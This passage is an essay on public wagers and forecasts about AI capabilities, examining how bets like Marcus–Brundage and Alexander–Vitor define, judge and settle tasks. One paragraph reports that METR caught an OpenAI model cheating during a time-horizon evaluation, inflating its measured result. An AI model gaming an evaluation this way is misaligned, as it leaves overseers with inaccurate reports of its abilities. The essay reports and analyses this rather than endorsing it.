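Some forecasters write the required success rate into the question. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 40% chance that an AI will be able to referee chess's touch-move rule, under which a player who touches a piece must move it. The AI would have to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. Another of Khoja's forecasts requires only a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least eight hours.

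Besiroglu combined the two standards in the prediction market he opened on his bet with Litt. The AI generally has to show that it can repeatedly produce *Annals*-quality papers. But Besiroglu endorsed an interpretation, given by ChatGPT in answer to a trader's question, under which one exceptional achievement, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, would also be enough. The November 2026 proof made with Claude could therefore settle the market by itself, if Claude worked autonomously enough.

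### Twenty proofs out of twenty

The mathematics task is the only one of the ten with a required number of successes. Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, so they skip routine steps and cite earlier theorems. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to translate it into a formal language and fill in every step. They also have to translate any cited theorem that nobody has translated yet, along with whatever its proof relies on. A ten-page paper can require hundreds of pages of extra work. The original task covered "arbitrary" proofs, including proofs that need this much work.

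Litt raised concerns about the structure of this task with Ernest Davis, who had first framed it, and Marcus and Brundage then made it easier in a footnote. The test will use only proofs whose theorems and definitions are already in formal libraries, or proofs that connect to those libraries through at most *N* pages of other papers, with *N* to be announced. The AI passes if it translates the proofs in 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics and gets all 20 right, though the judges have the final say.

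If an AI succeeds on each paper with probability *r*, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right with probability *r*<sup>20</sup>. This is 5% when *r* is 0.05<sup>1/20</sup>, or about 0.86. An AI with a success rate below 86% would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty, and in this sense a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is above about 86%. By the same calculation, a single success shows only that the rate is above 5%, which is why the reader was right to worry about the lone legal brief. An AI would need 299 successes in a row to show a rate above 99%.

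The result applies only to the kind of proof in the test, so it wouldn't show that the AI could translate 86% of all published proofs. The 86% figure also assumes one attempt, but the terms don't limit the number of attempts. If ten AI systems each had an 86% success rate and each took the test once, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one got a perfect score. The judges could deal with this by choosing 20 new papers after an AI passes and testing it again.

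Requiring a perfect score is also harsh on a good system. An AI with a 95% chance of success on each item would fail the test about 64% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would still fail 18% of the time. Brundage got an easier set of papers, but an AI needs a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance of passing.

Other people have turned the same sentence from Marcus's 2022 letter into different tests. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* requires AI to be able to translate at least 75% of the proofs that appear in 2029 in the main online archive of mathematics preprints. This is easier than having to get 20 out of 20, which an AI with a 75% success rate would do only about once in 300 tries, but new preprints are harder in that they often depend on theorems nobody has formalised. At one point, traders gave this an 83% chance. On Metaculus' *AI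 verification of math proofs by 2030*, which keeps the word "arbitrary", 140 forecasters gave 95.8%. The two figures may come from different dates, so the gap may not be due to the wording.

A reader commenting on Marcus's 2022 letter asked a question that neither the perfect score nor the 75% rule settles. A written proof may be too sketchy to determine a unique formal one, so the AI could produce a different proof that is valid and fits the description. Has it then translated the original? A computer can confirm that the new proof is correct, but not that it is the proof the mathematician had in mind.

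### When the proxy and the ability come apart

Translating twenty papers is a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for an ability that is hard to measure. An AI can meet the proxy without having the ability, or fail it despite having the ability. Both have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem describes a fault in a real open-source program, and the AI has to fix it without seeing the automated tests that check its work.

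The evaluation group METR studied whether fixes that pass these tests are good enough to use. For its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into such programs, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, after adjusting for their general strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had actually used. Some of the AI's code was merely untidy, but some of it broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the fault. The test scores therefore made the AIs look much more useful than they were, although METR warns that they had a single attempt and no feedback, and might have satisfied the maintainers with a chance to revise.

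OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite failure. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%. In one case the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so an AI could repair the fault correctly and still fail because it had chosen a different name.

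METR found this kind of error much less often. Its maintainers looked at rejected fixes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. But OpenAI had picked problems that its model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests reject correct work, and others accept incomplete fixes.

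The bet between Marcus and Brundage runs for three years, but OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. If the two had defined the coding task as a score on that benchmark, they would now be stuck with a test that its own publisher considers uninformative. One of their readers cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Companies compete on benchmarks, so a bettor who uses one in the terms has to worry about Goodhart's law even if the stake, like Marcus's $2,000, is too small for any company to train a model just to win it.

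With precise terms, someone can also be right about the world and lose the bet on a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says this is common enough on prediction markets that traders call the victim a "rulescuck".

Marcus and Brundage mostly avoided benchmarks and described the ability in ordinary language, which can make a term too strict or leave its difficulty unclear. Their coding task requires "bug-free" programs of more than 10,000 lines, a standard few human programmers could meet if it were taken literally. A Manifold market on the same task asks for "reasonably" bug-free code instead. A reader of the bet pointed out that 10,000 lines of a compiler are far harder to write than 10,000 lines of a blogging site, and that some programming languages pack much more logic into a line than others. The reader couldn't think of a way to define the difficulty without making the task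 too specific.

The film task has a similar gap, because people who have watched a film several times may still disagree about what a character did or believed. When readers raised this, Marcus replied that if he were a judge, he would accept "hard to say" from an AI that gave the considerations on each side. That standard is sensible, but the terms don't include it, and Marcus isn't one of the judges.

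## Who decides the outcome, and what happens when the parties disagree

A panel of judges will assess the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, and may take months to decide. Most bettors settle much more simply, usually with the loser conceding and paying.

### Ways of settling a bet

Conceding is quick and free, and the bettors know better than anyone else what they meant. Some concede early. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu also offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would be reached before 2026. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones included scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, and above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. One of the two later wrote on Manifold that they would very likely lose. He explained that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't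 thought carefully about the milestones.

Relying on the loser to concede doesn't work when both sides think they have won, or when one side does all the grading. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* found Marcus's verdicts on his own 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable".

A named judge can break a deadlock and use common sense in cases nobody foresaw. But both bettors then depend on one person's taste, and on that person still being willing to do the job years later.

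A panel depends less on one person's taste and can draw on more expertise. Marcus and Brundage need that range of expertise because few people could assess a legal brief, a screenplay and a formal proof. But in their announcement they don't name the judges, specify how many there will be or say whether a majority is enough. They have to agree on who sits on the panel, so either could hold up the result by rejecting every candidate. On Long Bets, the foundation decides when the bettors can't agree. There's no reason to expect bad faith from either man, but the best time to choose judges was December 2024, when neither knew who was winning.

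Bettors can avoid most of this by agreeing to use a published number, but they then depend on somebody else to produce it. The bettor who expected to lose on the 2026 milestones said he might still avoid losing if people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks he had chosen.

A source can also publish several numbers at once. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Two people who had bet on whether the figure would pass 24 hours would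 have had to settle how to count the cheating, which their terms probably wouldn't have covered.

A public vote dilutes any one judge's bias, but the people with money on the outcome are the most likely to vote, and they may vote on whether AI is impressive instead of on the bet's terms. The creator of the Manifold market on Marcus's 2029 predictions plans to resolve it by some sort of "general consensus" and isn't betting on it because that standard is so vague. A market price can't settle a bet, because someone still has to decide how the market resolves.

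Some forecasters now ask AI models to judge whether a forecast has come true. *Hurtling through 2026* uses two models, Sol and Fable, to help grade a set of capability forecasts. One forecast was about AI making a game from a one-paragraph prompt. Both models judged that AI had probably done this already, citing games on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that people had put far more work into most of those games than writing one paragraph. The models had accepted evidence for a looser claim than the one in the forecast, a mistake that human judges make too.

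### Scott Alexander's bet with Vitor

One small bet from 2022 involved nearly all of these methods. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had been trying out DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had just released. It could draw the objects in a description but kept mixing up how they related to each other, a weakness in what researchers call compositionality. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut.

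Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought this naive. In his view the failures showed that these systems had no internal model of the world, and truly solving the problem might take something close to general intelligence. As Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts, they bet $100 on five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
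- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern would decide.

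The rule sets a strict standard for a correct picture but doesn't require the model to meet it often. A model that gets any given picture right one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture for a prompt, and a 77% chance of doing so for three or more prompts, which would win the bet for Alexander.

Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he reported that Google had let him run the prompts on its unreleased model Imagen, and he gave it the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. The robot farmer didn't look much like a farmer, but it wore a little hat, and Alexander thought it deserved some leniency because the original bet hadn't involved robots. (In 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to the substitution.)

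His readers objected that the pictures didn't match the prompts in every detail. The argument grew until Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company whose workers label data and rate AI output, had ten raters compare each picture with its prompt. Nine said the best cat picture matched. They split five to five on the best llama picture, mostly over whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

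Surge AI had also asked workers to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, which was a much harder test. They saw a bell around the llama's neck or hanging from its snout, and they took the raven's key for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut. None of them placed the cat in a factory, so even the one clear success might have failed if the raters hadn't known the prompts. Alexander knew the prompts too, and he also had $100 and an argument at stake. On 8 October 2022 he withdrew his claim in a list of corrections on Astral Codex Ten.

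In January 2024 Surge AI repeated the test with newer models. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, credited DALL-E 3 with two of the five prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures passed, but only two of its ten farmer pictures did, mostly because the basketballs looked orange. The model came close on the astronaut prompt. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated apart from the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held the fox but one worker mistook the lipstick for a cherry. All fifty of Midjourney's pictures failed.

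Prediction markets had put a 62% chance on Chen ruling that an AI had passed by the end of 2023, and some traders were furious with him. They had really been forecasting how strict he would be, and a market can't set the standard for details such as how red a basketball has to be.

The strictness mattered again in December 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives Google's newer model four prompts out of five. Alexander looked at what seem to be the same pictures and gave it three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Three was still enough to win, so he tried to get Chen to confirm the result. Chen, who had volunteered to check the pictures and had no duty to do it again, didn't respond, and Alexander let the bet run to its deadline.

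On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, which got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Waiting had made Alexander's case much stronger than it was in 2022, when it depended on a globe and a hat. He published the result on 8 July.

### What the settlement left open

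Alexander had introduced the wager as a test of whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so AI companies could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked ChatGPT 4o to draw a new scene with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

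This shows that the model hadn't mastered compositionality, but not that it had merely memorised the five pictures. A reader of Astral Codex Ten altered two of Marcus's 2022 examples so that the model couldn't have learned them, and it drew both correctly, including a horse riding a cowboy. Alexander had also shown it failing on a harder prompt of his own. The model seems to have become much better at such scenes in general while still failing when there was too much to keep track of.

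Bettors can deal with the training problem by having the judge write new prompts of the same difficulty on the day of judging, or by sealing some prompts at the start. Either method would have made Alexander's win better evidence about the ability and not only about five pictures.

New prompts wouldn't have settled Alexander's argument with Marcus, though. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Ernest Davis would find plenty of failures in its reasoning. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, because he expected them to succeed. Alexander and Marcus disagreed about whether such failures would keep disappearing as models grew, and neither had proposed a bet on that. In 2025 Marcus predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and invited Alexander to make another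 bet.

### Has AI already done some of Marcus's tasks?

The terms of the bet between Marcus and Brundage don't specify who can call in the judges early, so in 2026 people scored the tasks themselves. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, spent 26 minutes of an episode that summer on the predictions in Marcus's 2022 letter to Musk, and promised in his show notes to "demolish" them. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, praised Marcus for making testable predictions. On 2 September Marcus wrote that of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet, the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

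Shapira and Marcus can't both be right. If the 2022 prediction has already failed without a robot that can do the cooking task, AI must be able to do at least three of the letter's other four tasks. All four are also in the bet with Brundage, where the proof task is a little easier, so AI that can do the letter's version can do the bet's too. With only three tasks done, Brundage would still need five more to win.

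A prediction that AI won't do something by 2029 can't be confirmed until the deadline, though it can be proved wrong sooner. Similarly, Marcus can't win until the end of 2027, but Brundage could win earlier.

Marcus's count also reflects a strict standard for saying that AI can do something. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that good results on well-known tasks are not enough for general intelligence, which has to be robust and hold up in new situations. Someone who holds this view will look for failures and someone who rejects it will look for successes, and both will find some. But in April 2024 Marcus had allowed that AI might do some of the things on his lists by the end of 2025. His count of about zero in September 2026 means either that AI improved more slowly than he had thought it might or that he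 is grading severely.

The terms require only that "there exist" AI systems that can do a task, so a failure by one chatbot proves little if a better one succeeds. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* makes this complaint about some of Marcus's examples from early 2025. It repeats several of his requests, such as building a table of US states, and doesn't find the errors he reported.

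The evidence on films is thin and comes mostly from 2025, when Marcus and readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about one of his older challenges. It was to build a program that could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. Marcus said that of course nobody had solved it. One reader pointed out that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's AI about a video, but had no figures on its accuracy. Others thought that a good language model could answer from a transcript. Another replied that a transcript leaves out the actors' facial expressions, and that for a famous series the AI could repeat fans' explanations.

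The terms deal with the fans by requiring a film the AI hasn't seen before. The AI must also "watch" the film, which, taken literally, rules out using the transcript, and know when to laugh. One reader planned to test this last requirement by marking where he laughed in episodes of *The Simpsons* and comparing notes with an AI, but he gave up because he couldn't find accurate scripts. AI can probably follow the plot of most new films, but a judge would want to see something like his experiment before accepting that it meets the other requirements.

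**Novels.** A novel is already text, so there is no argument about transcripts. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. That forecast reflects how easy they thought the task was, not whether AI can do it now. Judges could disagree about the word "reliably". If an AI answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly, one judge might pass it for doing better than most readers, and another might fail it for inventing five things. Marcus wrote in September that there are many things smart people can "(usually)" do and machines can't. That suggests a fair standard would be that the AI makes no more mistakes than an ordinary person who has just read the book. AI has probably met that standard.

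**Code.** Shapira called another part of the same episode "Claude Code Is Doing My Job", after Anthropic's programming tool. It must seem obvious to someone in his position that AI can write a long program. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October study that found programmers using AI agents produced more code without finishing more software, because people still had to review it all. The need for review is hard to reconcile with code that is "reliably" free of bugs, although companies also review code written by human programmers.

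If "bug-free" is read literally, Marcus is right about this task and would probably remain right for years. But the terms also let the AI build the program through "interactions with a non-expert user", which helps Brundage. If those interactions can include the user reporting faults and the AI fixing them, the AI only has to end up with a program that works.

Marcus's count looks weakest on formal proofs, partly because he made it before the biggest results. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, after using about three hours of computing on each question. According to his *AI #196*, the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge, ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000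 lines.

The bet requires an AI to translate other people's proofs, which is a different skill from writing its own. An AI working on its own proof can choose steps that are easy to formalise, but a translator has to follow the author's route. Still, an AI that could write a checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis could probably translate papers whose background is already in the formal libraries. Nobody can choose the twenty test papers until Marcus and Brundage announce how many pages of outside reading a paper may require. The word "arbitrary" in the bet also leaves a sceptic free to pick the hardest papers that qualify.

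Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI's October results might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI hadn't revealed how often its system failed. The failure rate matters for the bet because an AI has to get all twenty papers right, though it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's proofs are correct.

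On an ordinary reading of the words, AI has probably done two of the four tasks, the novels and the proofs. The case for the films and the code is less clear. Shapira needs three of the four, while Marcus allows none.

It also shows how much the bet with Brundage could depend on a single word. In November 2026, Zvi still called AI models "remarkably bad" at writing, so they will have to improve a great deal to produce a prize-worthy book or screenplay by the end of 2027. If AI fails at both, Marcus needs only one more failure to win, and a panel that took "bug-free" literally would give him that failure.

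### Keeping a record of the terms

A panel can read the terms Marcus and Brundage agreed on. Marcus also had an exchange about AI mathematics in October 2022 with Christian Szegedy, a researcher in the field, who brought it up again in October 2026, around the time of OpenAI's results. But no stake, deadline or judge for a bet between them appears to be on public record, so it was probably an argument, or at most an offer. If the two men now remember it differently, an old post may not settle the matter, because people delete posts, and a screenshot of an offer may not show whether the other person accepted it, refused it or asked for different terms.

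In May 2022, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested that Marcus and Musk record their bet on Long Bets, where it would have had a permanent page. Marcus mentioned her suggestion in his letter to Musk. Bettors who don't want to pay the Long Bets fee can save a dated copy of their terms with a web archive. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades predictions about AI, saves the sources it quotes in the same way.

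Even the well-documented bet between Alexander and Vitor was misreported. When Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, he quoted the terms but left out the sentences about the stake and the judge. Surge AI then told its readers that he stood to win $3,000. Under the full terms, he stood to win $100 and Gwern was the judge, but Gwern did not give a ruling for almost three years.

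## Wagers on general-purpose robots

As far as the public record shows, Marcus has offered to bet on a robot only once, in his 2022 letter to Musk. Musk had told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and that "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then". *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (The Next Web, 2022) quotes the full remark, which ended with Musk hoping that there would also be people on Mars.

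Marcus answered the next day with a list of things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

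Marcus ordered the five tasks by how hard people find them, which put cooking in the middle. Musk would win if AI managed three of them. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to manage all three.

Marcus offered to bet $100,000. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer at Carnegie Mellon, was the first to match it, and others soon brought the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus reported that Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, thought passing the tests would signify real progress. They also reported that a large AI conference had offered to host a debate. Marcus told VentureBeat (2022) that he would welcome a public debate "with or without cash on the line". Musk never replied to this offer or to Marcus's later ones.

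Marcus never finished the terms because he had no opponent. He didn't name a judge or define "competent cook", and he left the ground rules for the two men to settle if Musk accepted.

### Is a home robot harder than a self-driving car?

Tesla was working on both self-driving cars and a humanoid robot called Optimus. Marcus told Musk that a domestic robot would need far more general intelligence than a car, because roads are built to similar standards from town to town, while every home is different and has its own dangers. He also argued that systems trained on large amounts of data do well in common situations and badly in rare ones, citing a Tesla that had recently driven itself into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport.

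When The Next Web asked Marcus about Optimus that week, he said the problems Tesla would have to solve included getting the robot to control its movements, understand what people wanted, and plan how to do it safely. He said of building truly general-purpose humanoid robots at scale, "I don't see it happening this decade." That forecast differs from the claim in his letter. A single robot that cooked well in any kitchen would meet the letter's condition, even if it was not humanoid and was never built at scale.

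Marcus is right that homes vary more than roads, but driving also requires more reliability than housework. A car can't pause on a motorway, and one mistake can kill someone, whereas a robot cook can take the pan off the heat and wait, and a ruined omelette does little harm. Barnett and Besiroglu's published offer of April 2022 reflects this difference. They would have accepted a robot that made errors in just under 1% of its dishwashing tests, but they required Tesla's cars to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Home robots may therefore be useful even if they are far less dependable than a car has to be.

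### The cook and the cup of coffee

Marcus described his cooking task as an extension of a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. In Wozniak's test, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen, works out which tools and ingredients it needs, and makes a cup of coffee. The robot has to both find and handle objects, but the test sets no standard of reliability, so a robot could pass by making one good cup.

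In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 73% chance that a robot would pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test by the end of 2028. Another Manifold market on robots making coffee has a deadline a year later, limits the robot to 20 minutes, and requires a public report on how the robot works.

Forecasters think a robot cook is much less likely. On Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, the median forecast from 302 people in July 2025 was a 26% chance of one before 2030. Barnett wrote the question, and Manifold reproduces its terms for a small market of its own. The terms are far more exact than Marcus's. The robot has to cook in at least three kitchens that it didn't see in training and make at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook. Each dish must combine three or more ingredients and involve more than microwaving them on a plate. The robot may fail on no more than 1%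 of dishes and take no more than 130% of a professional cook's time. It gets up to a week to learn where things are and how to use them.

Much of the gap between 73% and 26% probably comes from the different terms of the two tests. A robot that makes good coffee four times in five could easily pass Wozniak's test but would have almost no chance of passing Barnett's. Some of the gap may also come from the dates of the forecasts, and the coffee market had only 22 traders.

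The minimum evidence under Barnett's terms, twenty dishes without a failure, would support a success rate of only about 86%, not the 99% that the terms require. The Metaculus staff have discretion over the result, so they could ask for more evidence, but a bettor can't know in advance whether they will.

### How little the cook matters to Marcus's bet

Even if Musk had accepted, the result would have been very weak evidence about robots. The cooking task would have affected the outcome only if AI did exactly two of the other four tasks. Musk would have won anyway with three or more and lost anyway with fewer than two.

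Suppose AI has a 90% chance of doing each of the other four, independently. If a robot cook is impossible, Musk needs at least three of the four, and his chance of winning is

4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ = 94.8%.

If a robot cook is certain, Musk needs only two of the other four, and his chance rises to 99.6%. Someone who learned that the robot problem was solved would therefore raise their estimate of his chances by less than five percentage points.

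A reader would also usually learn little about robots from the result. One who starts with the forecasters' 26% for the cook and hears only that Musk has won should raise the figure to 27%. News that Marcus had won would lower it to about 2%, but on these assumptions he would win only 4% of the time.

The cooking task would matter more if the other tasks were harder. If each of the others had a 50% chance of success, cooking would decide the bet 37.5% of the time, and those odds may have been closer to what people expected in 2022. But the requirement for a single system makes cooking matter less. A company might build an excellent robot chef, but under the 2024 clarification it would help Musk only if the same system could also do two of the on-screen tasks.

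Marcus did get a bet with Brundage, but they left out tasks that involve physical action, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. They did so because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics than to other areas.

Brundage's unfamiliarity with robotics is a good reason not to bet on it, because he staked $20,000 at odds that require 91% confidence. The worry about hardware looks weaker now. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson said he had expected tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots then did both with cameras and simple grippers after their makers trained them on more demonstrations, so better training was enough for at least those tasks.

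There is no sign of a separate bet on general-purpose robots. Marcus's later list of predictions for 2029, which Manifold turned into a market, includes one about humanoid home robots, but he staked nothing on it. His wager on general-purpose robots is therefore still an offer.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's dishwashing robot

The accepted bet that comes closest is the one Barnett and Besiroglu made in 2022. They bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen:

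- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam
- someone trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- AI scores above 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt
- AI wins a gold medal under the rules of a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad
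- a robot reliably washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time a person takes
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

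Barnett and Besiroglu defined the robot's task more carefully than Marcus had. They required a public video or report that gave the robot's error rate and let a reader work out how long it took to unload and stack at least ten dishes. The dishes had to start in natural positions so that nobody could program the movements in advance. An error was anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in an ordinary home, even if nothing broke. For the human speed, they used a blog post that timed people doing the dishes.

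Their way of settling disputes was worse. They would email the first author of the paper, post or video to ask whether the system met the terms, but that person would usually have built the robot and might be trying to sell it.

They never needed to send that email, because Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Progress on the other items had convinced them they would lose. By then, Barnett had looked at the MATH problems and judged that about 80% were routine. He had also realised that most people drive more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He found fault with nearly every item in the bet, but he wrote of the dishes item, "I still suspect we were fundamentally right about this one."

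Barnett lost money on a bet that included a robot, but he didn't change his mind about robots and had no reason to. The problem, as with Marcus's cook, is that the bet listed a robot alongside several digital tasks. The robot could change the outcome only if exactly one of the other six things happened, which has a 9% chance if each is independent and has a 50% chance of happening.

In the discussion below the offer, Barnett and his readers debated whether a robot belonged on the list. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. One reader answered that an AGI might become dictator of every country without being able to wash a dish. The person whose post had prompted the bet argued that an AI could become extremely good at software engineering with a fairly crude model of the physical world, but that driving and handling objects require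 a very good model, as well as solutions to control problems that have little to do with symbolic reasoning.

The evidence so far favors the readers' side of this argument. Even after Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Yann LeCun could still object that robots were no match for an eight-year-old. If digital skills can get this far ahead of physical ones, forecasting robot abilities requires bets specifically about robots, rather than about AI in general.

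### Other offers, and why bets are scarce

One person tried to do this in 1991. Josh Storrs Hall offered Robin Hanson $100 against $50 that by 2010 a robot would be able to clean an ordinary house as well as Hall's own cleaning service did, which meant vacuuming, dusting and scrubbing the bathroom fixtures. (Hall would also lose if someone had successfully copied a living human brain into a computer by then.)

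Hanson had published his case for betting on science only the year before, but he turned Hall down. He put the chance of such a robot between one in five and four in five, and concluded that he and Hall didn't disagree. At Hall's odds, though, the bet was worth taking if Hanson thought the chance was below two in three. At one in two, the midpoint of his range, his expected gain was $25. In *I Was Wrong*, Hanson admits that he should have accepted, and that he should have asked older researchers, who had seen how slowly the field moved. He doesn't mention that the bet was a good one even on his estimate at the time.

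Vague ranges like Hanson's are a common reason why bets fail to happen, but there are others. Since 2018, *AI Magazine* has run a column that collects bets among AI researchers. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker report in *Betting on bets* that everybody liked the idea but almost nobody took part. In three years they published three full bets, on voice interfaces, autonomous weapons and the human labelling of data, which they obtained by what they call arm twisting. Each took several months to write. They blame the low participation on the even chance of being publicly wrong, the lack of career credit, and the difficulty of finding a question on which two researchers really disagree.

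No founder of a robot company appears to have accepted a public bet on a household robot, though founders have opinions about when such robots will arrive and can afford the stakes. They have little reason to bet, because they already stand to lose a fortune if the robots don't work. A bet would add almost nothing to their incentive to be right, and losing it would bring embarrassing press coverage.

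Holson got around the shortage of opponents by offering medals. In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set fifteen household tasks, from opening a door with a round knob to peeling an orange by hand. Holson asked for uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously, and allowed it ten times as long as he had taken. This was a prize rather than a wager, since he owed the winners only a medal, but he did attach dates to some tasks. For example, he thought a robot would hang up and button a dress shirt in three to ten years.

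Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. The company Physical Intelligence did 11 of the 15 tasks within months, though the dress shirt was among those nobody had managed. Holson cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least fifteen years to at least six. A prize with dated forecasts thus changed an expert's mind about robots, which neither Marcus's offer nor the bet Barnett conceded could easily have done.

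Holson followed with fifteen harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. One is to fry an egg and slide it onto a plate with the yolk intact, which he himself manages only two times out of three.

### A better kitchen term

Together, these offers and questions contain most of what a good bet on a robot cook would need, but none has all of it.

| Test | Unfamiliar places | Failures allowed | Time allowed | Teleoperation |
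|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: cook | An "arbitrary" kitchen | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Metaculus: cook | Three kitchens | 1% | 130% of a professional's | Not mentioned in the main criteria |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: dishes | Natural starting positions | Under 1% | Under 120% of a person's | Not mentioned |
| Manifold: household robot | A variety of homes | 5% | 500% of a person's | Excluded |
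| Holson: fifteen tasks | None required | One success is enough | Ten times Holson's | Excluded |

Manifold's market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* requires a robot to do at least five kinds of chore before 2030. Traders gave it a 49% chance in December 2025.

Two people who disagree about robot cooks could use a term like this one, changing the figures to suit themselves:

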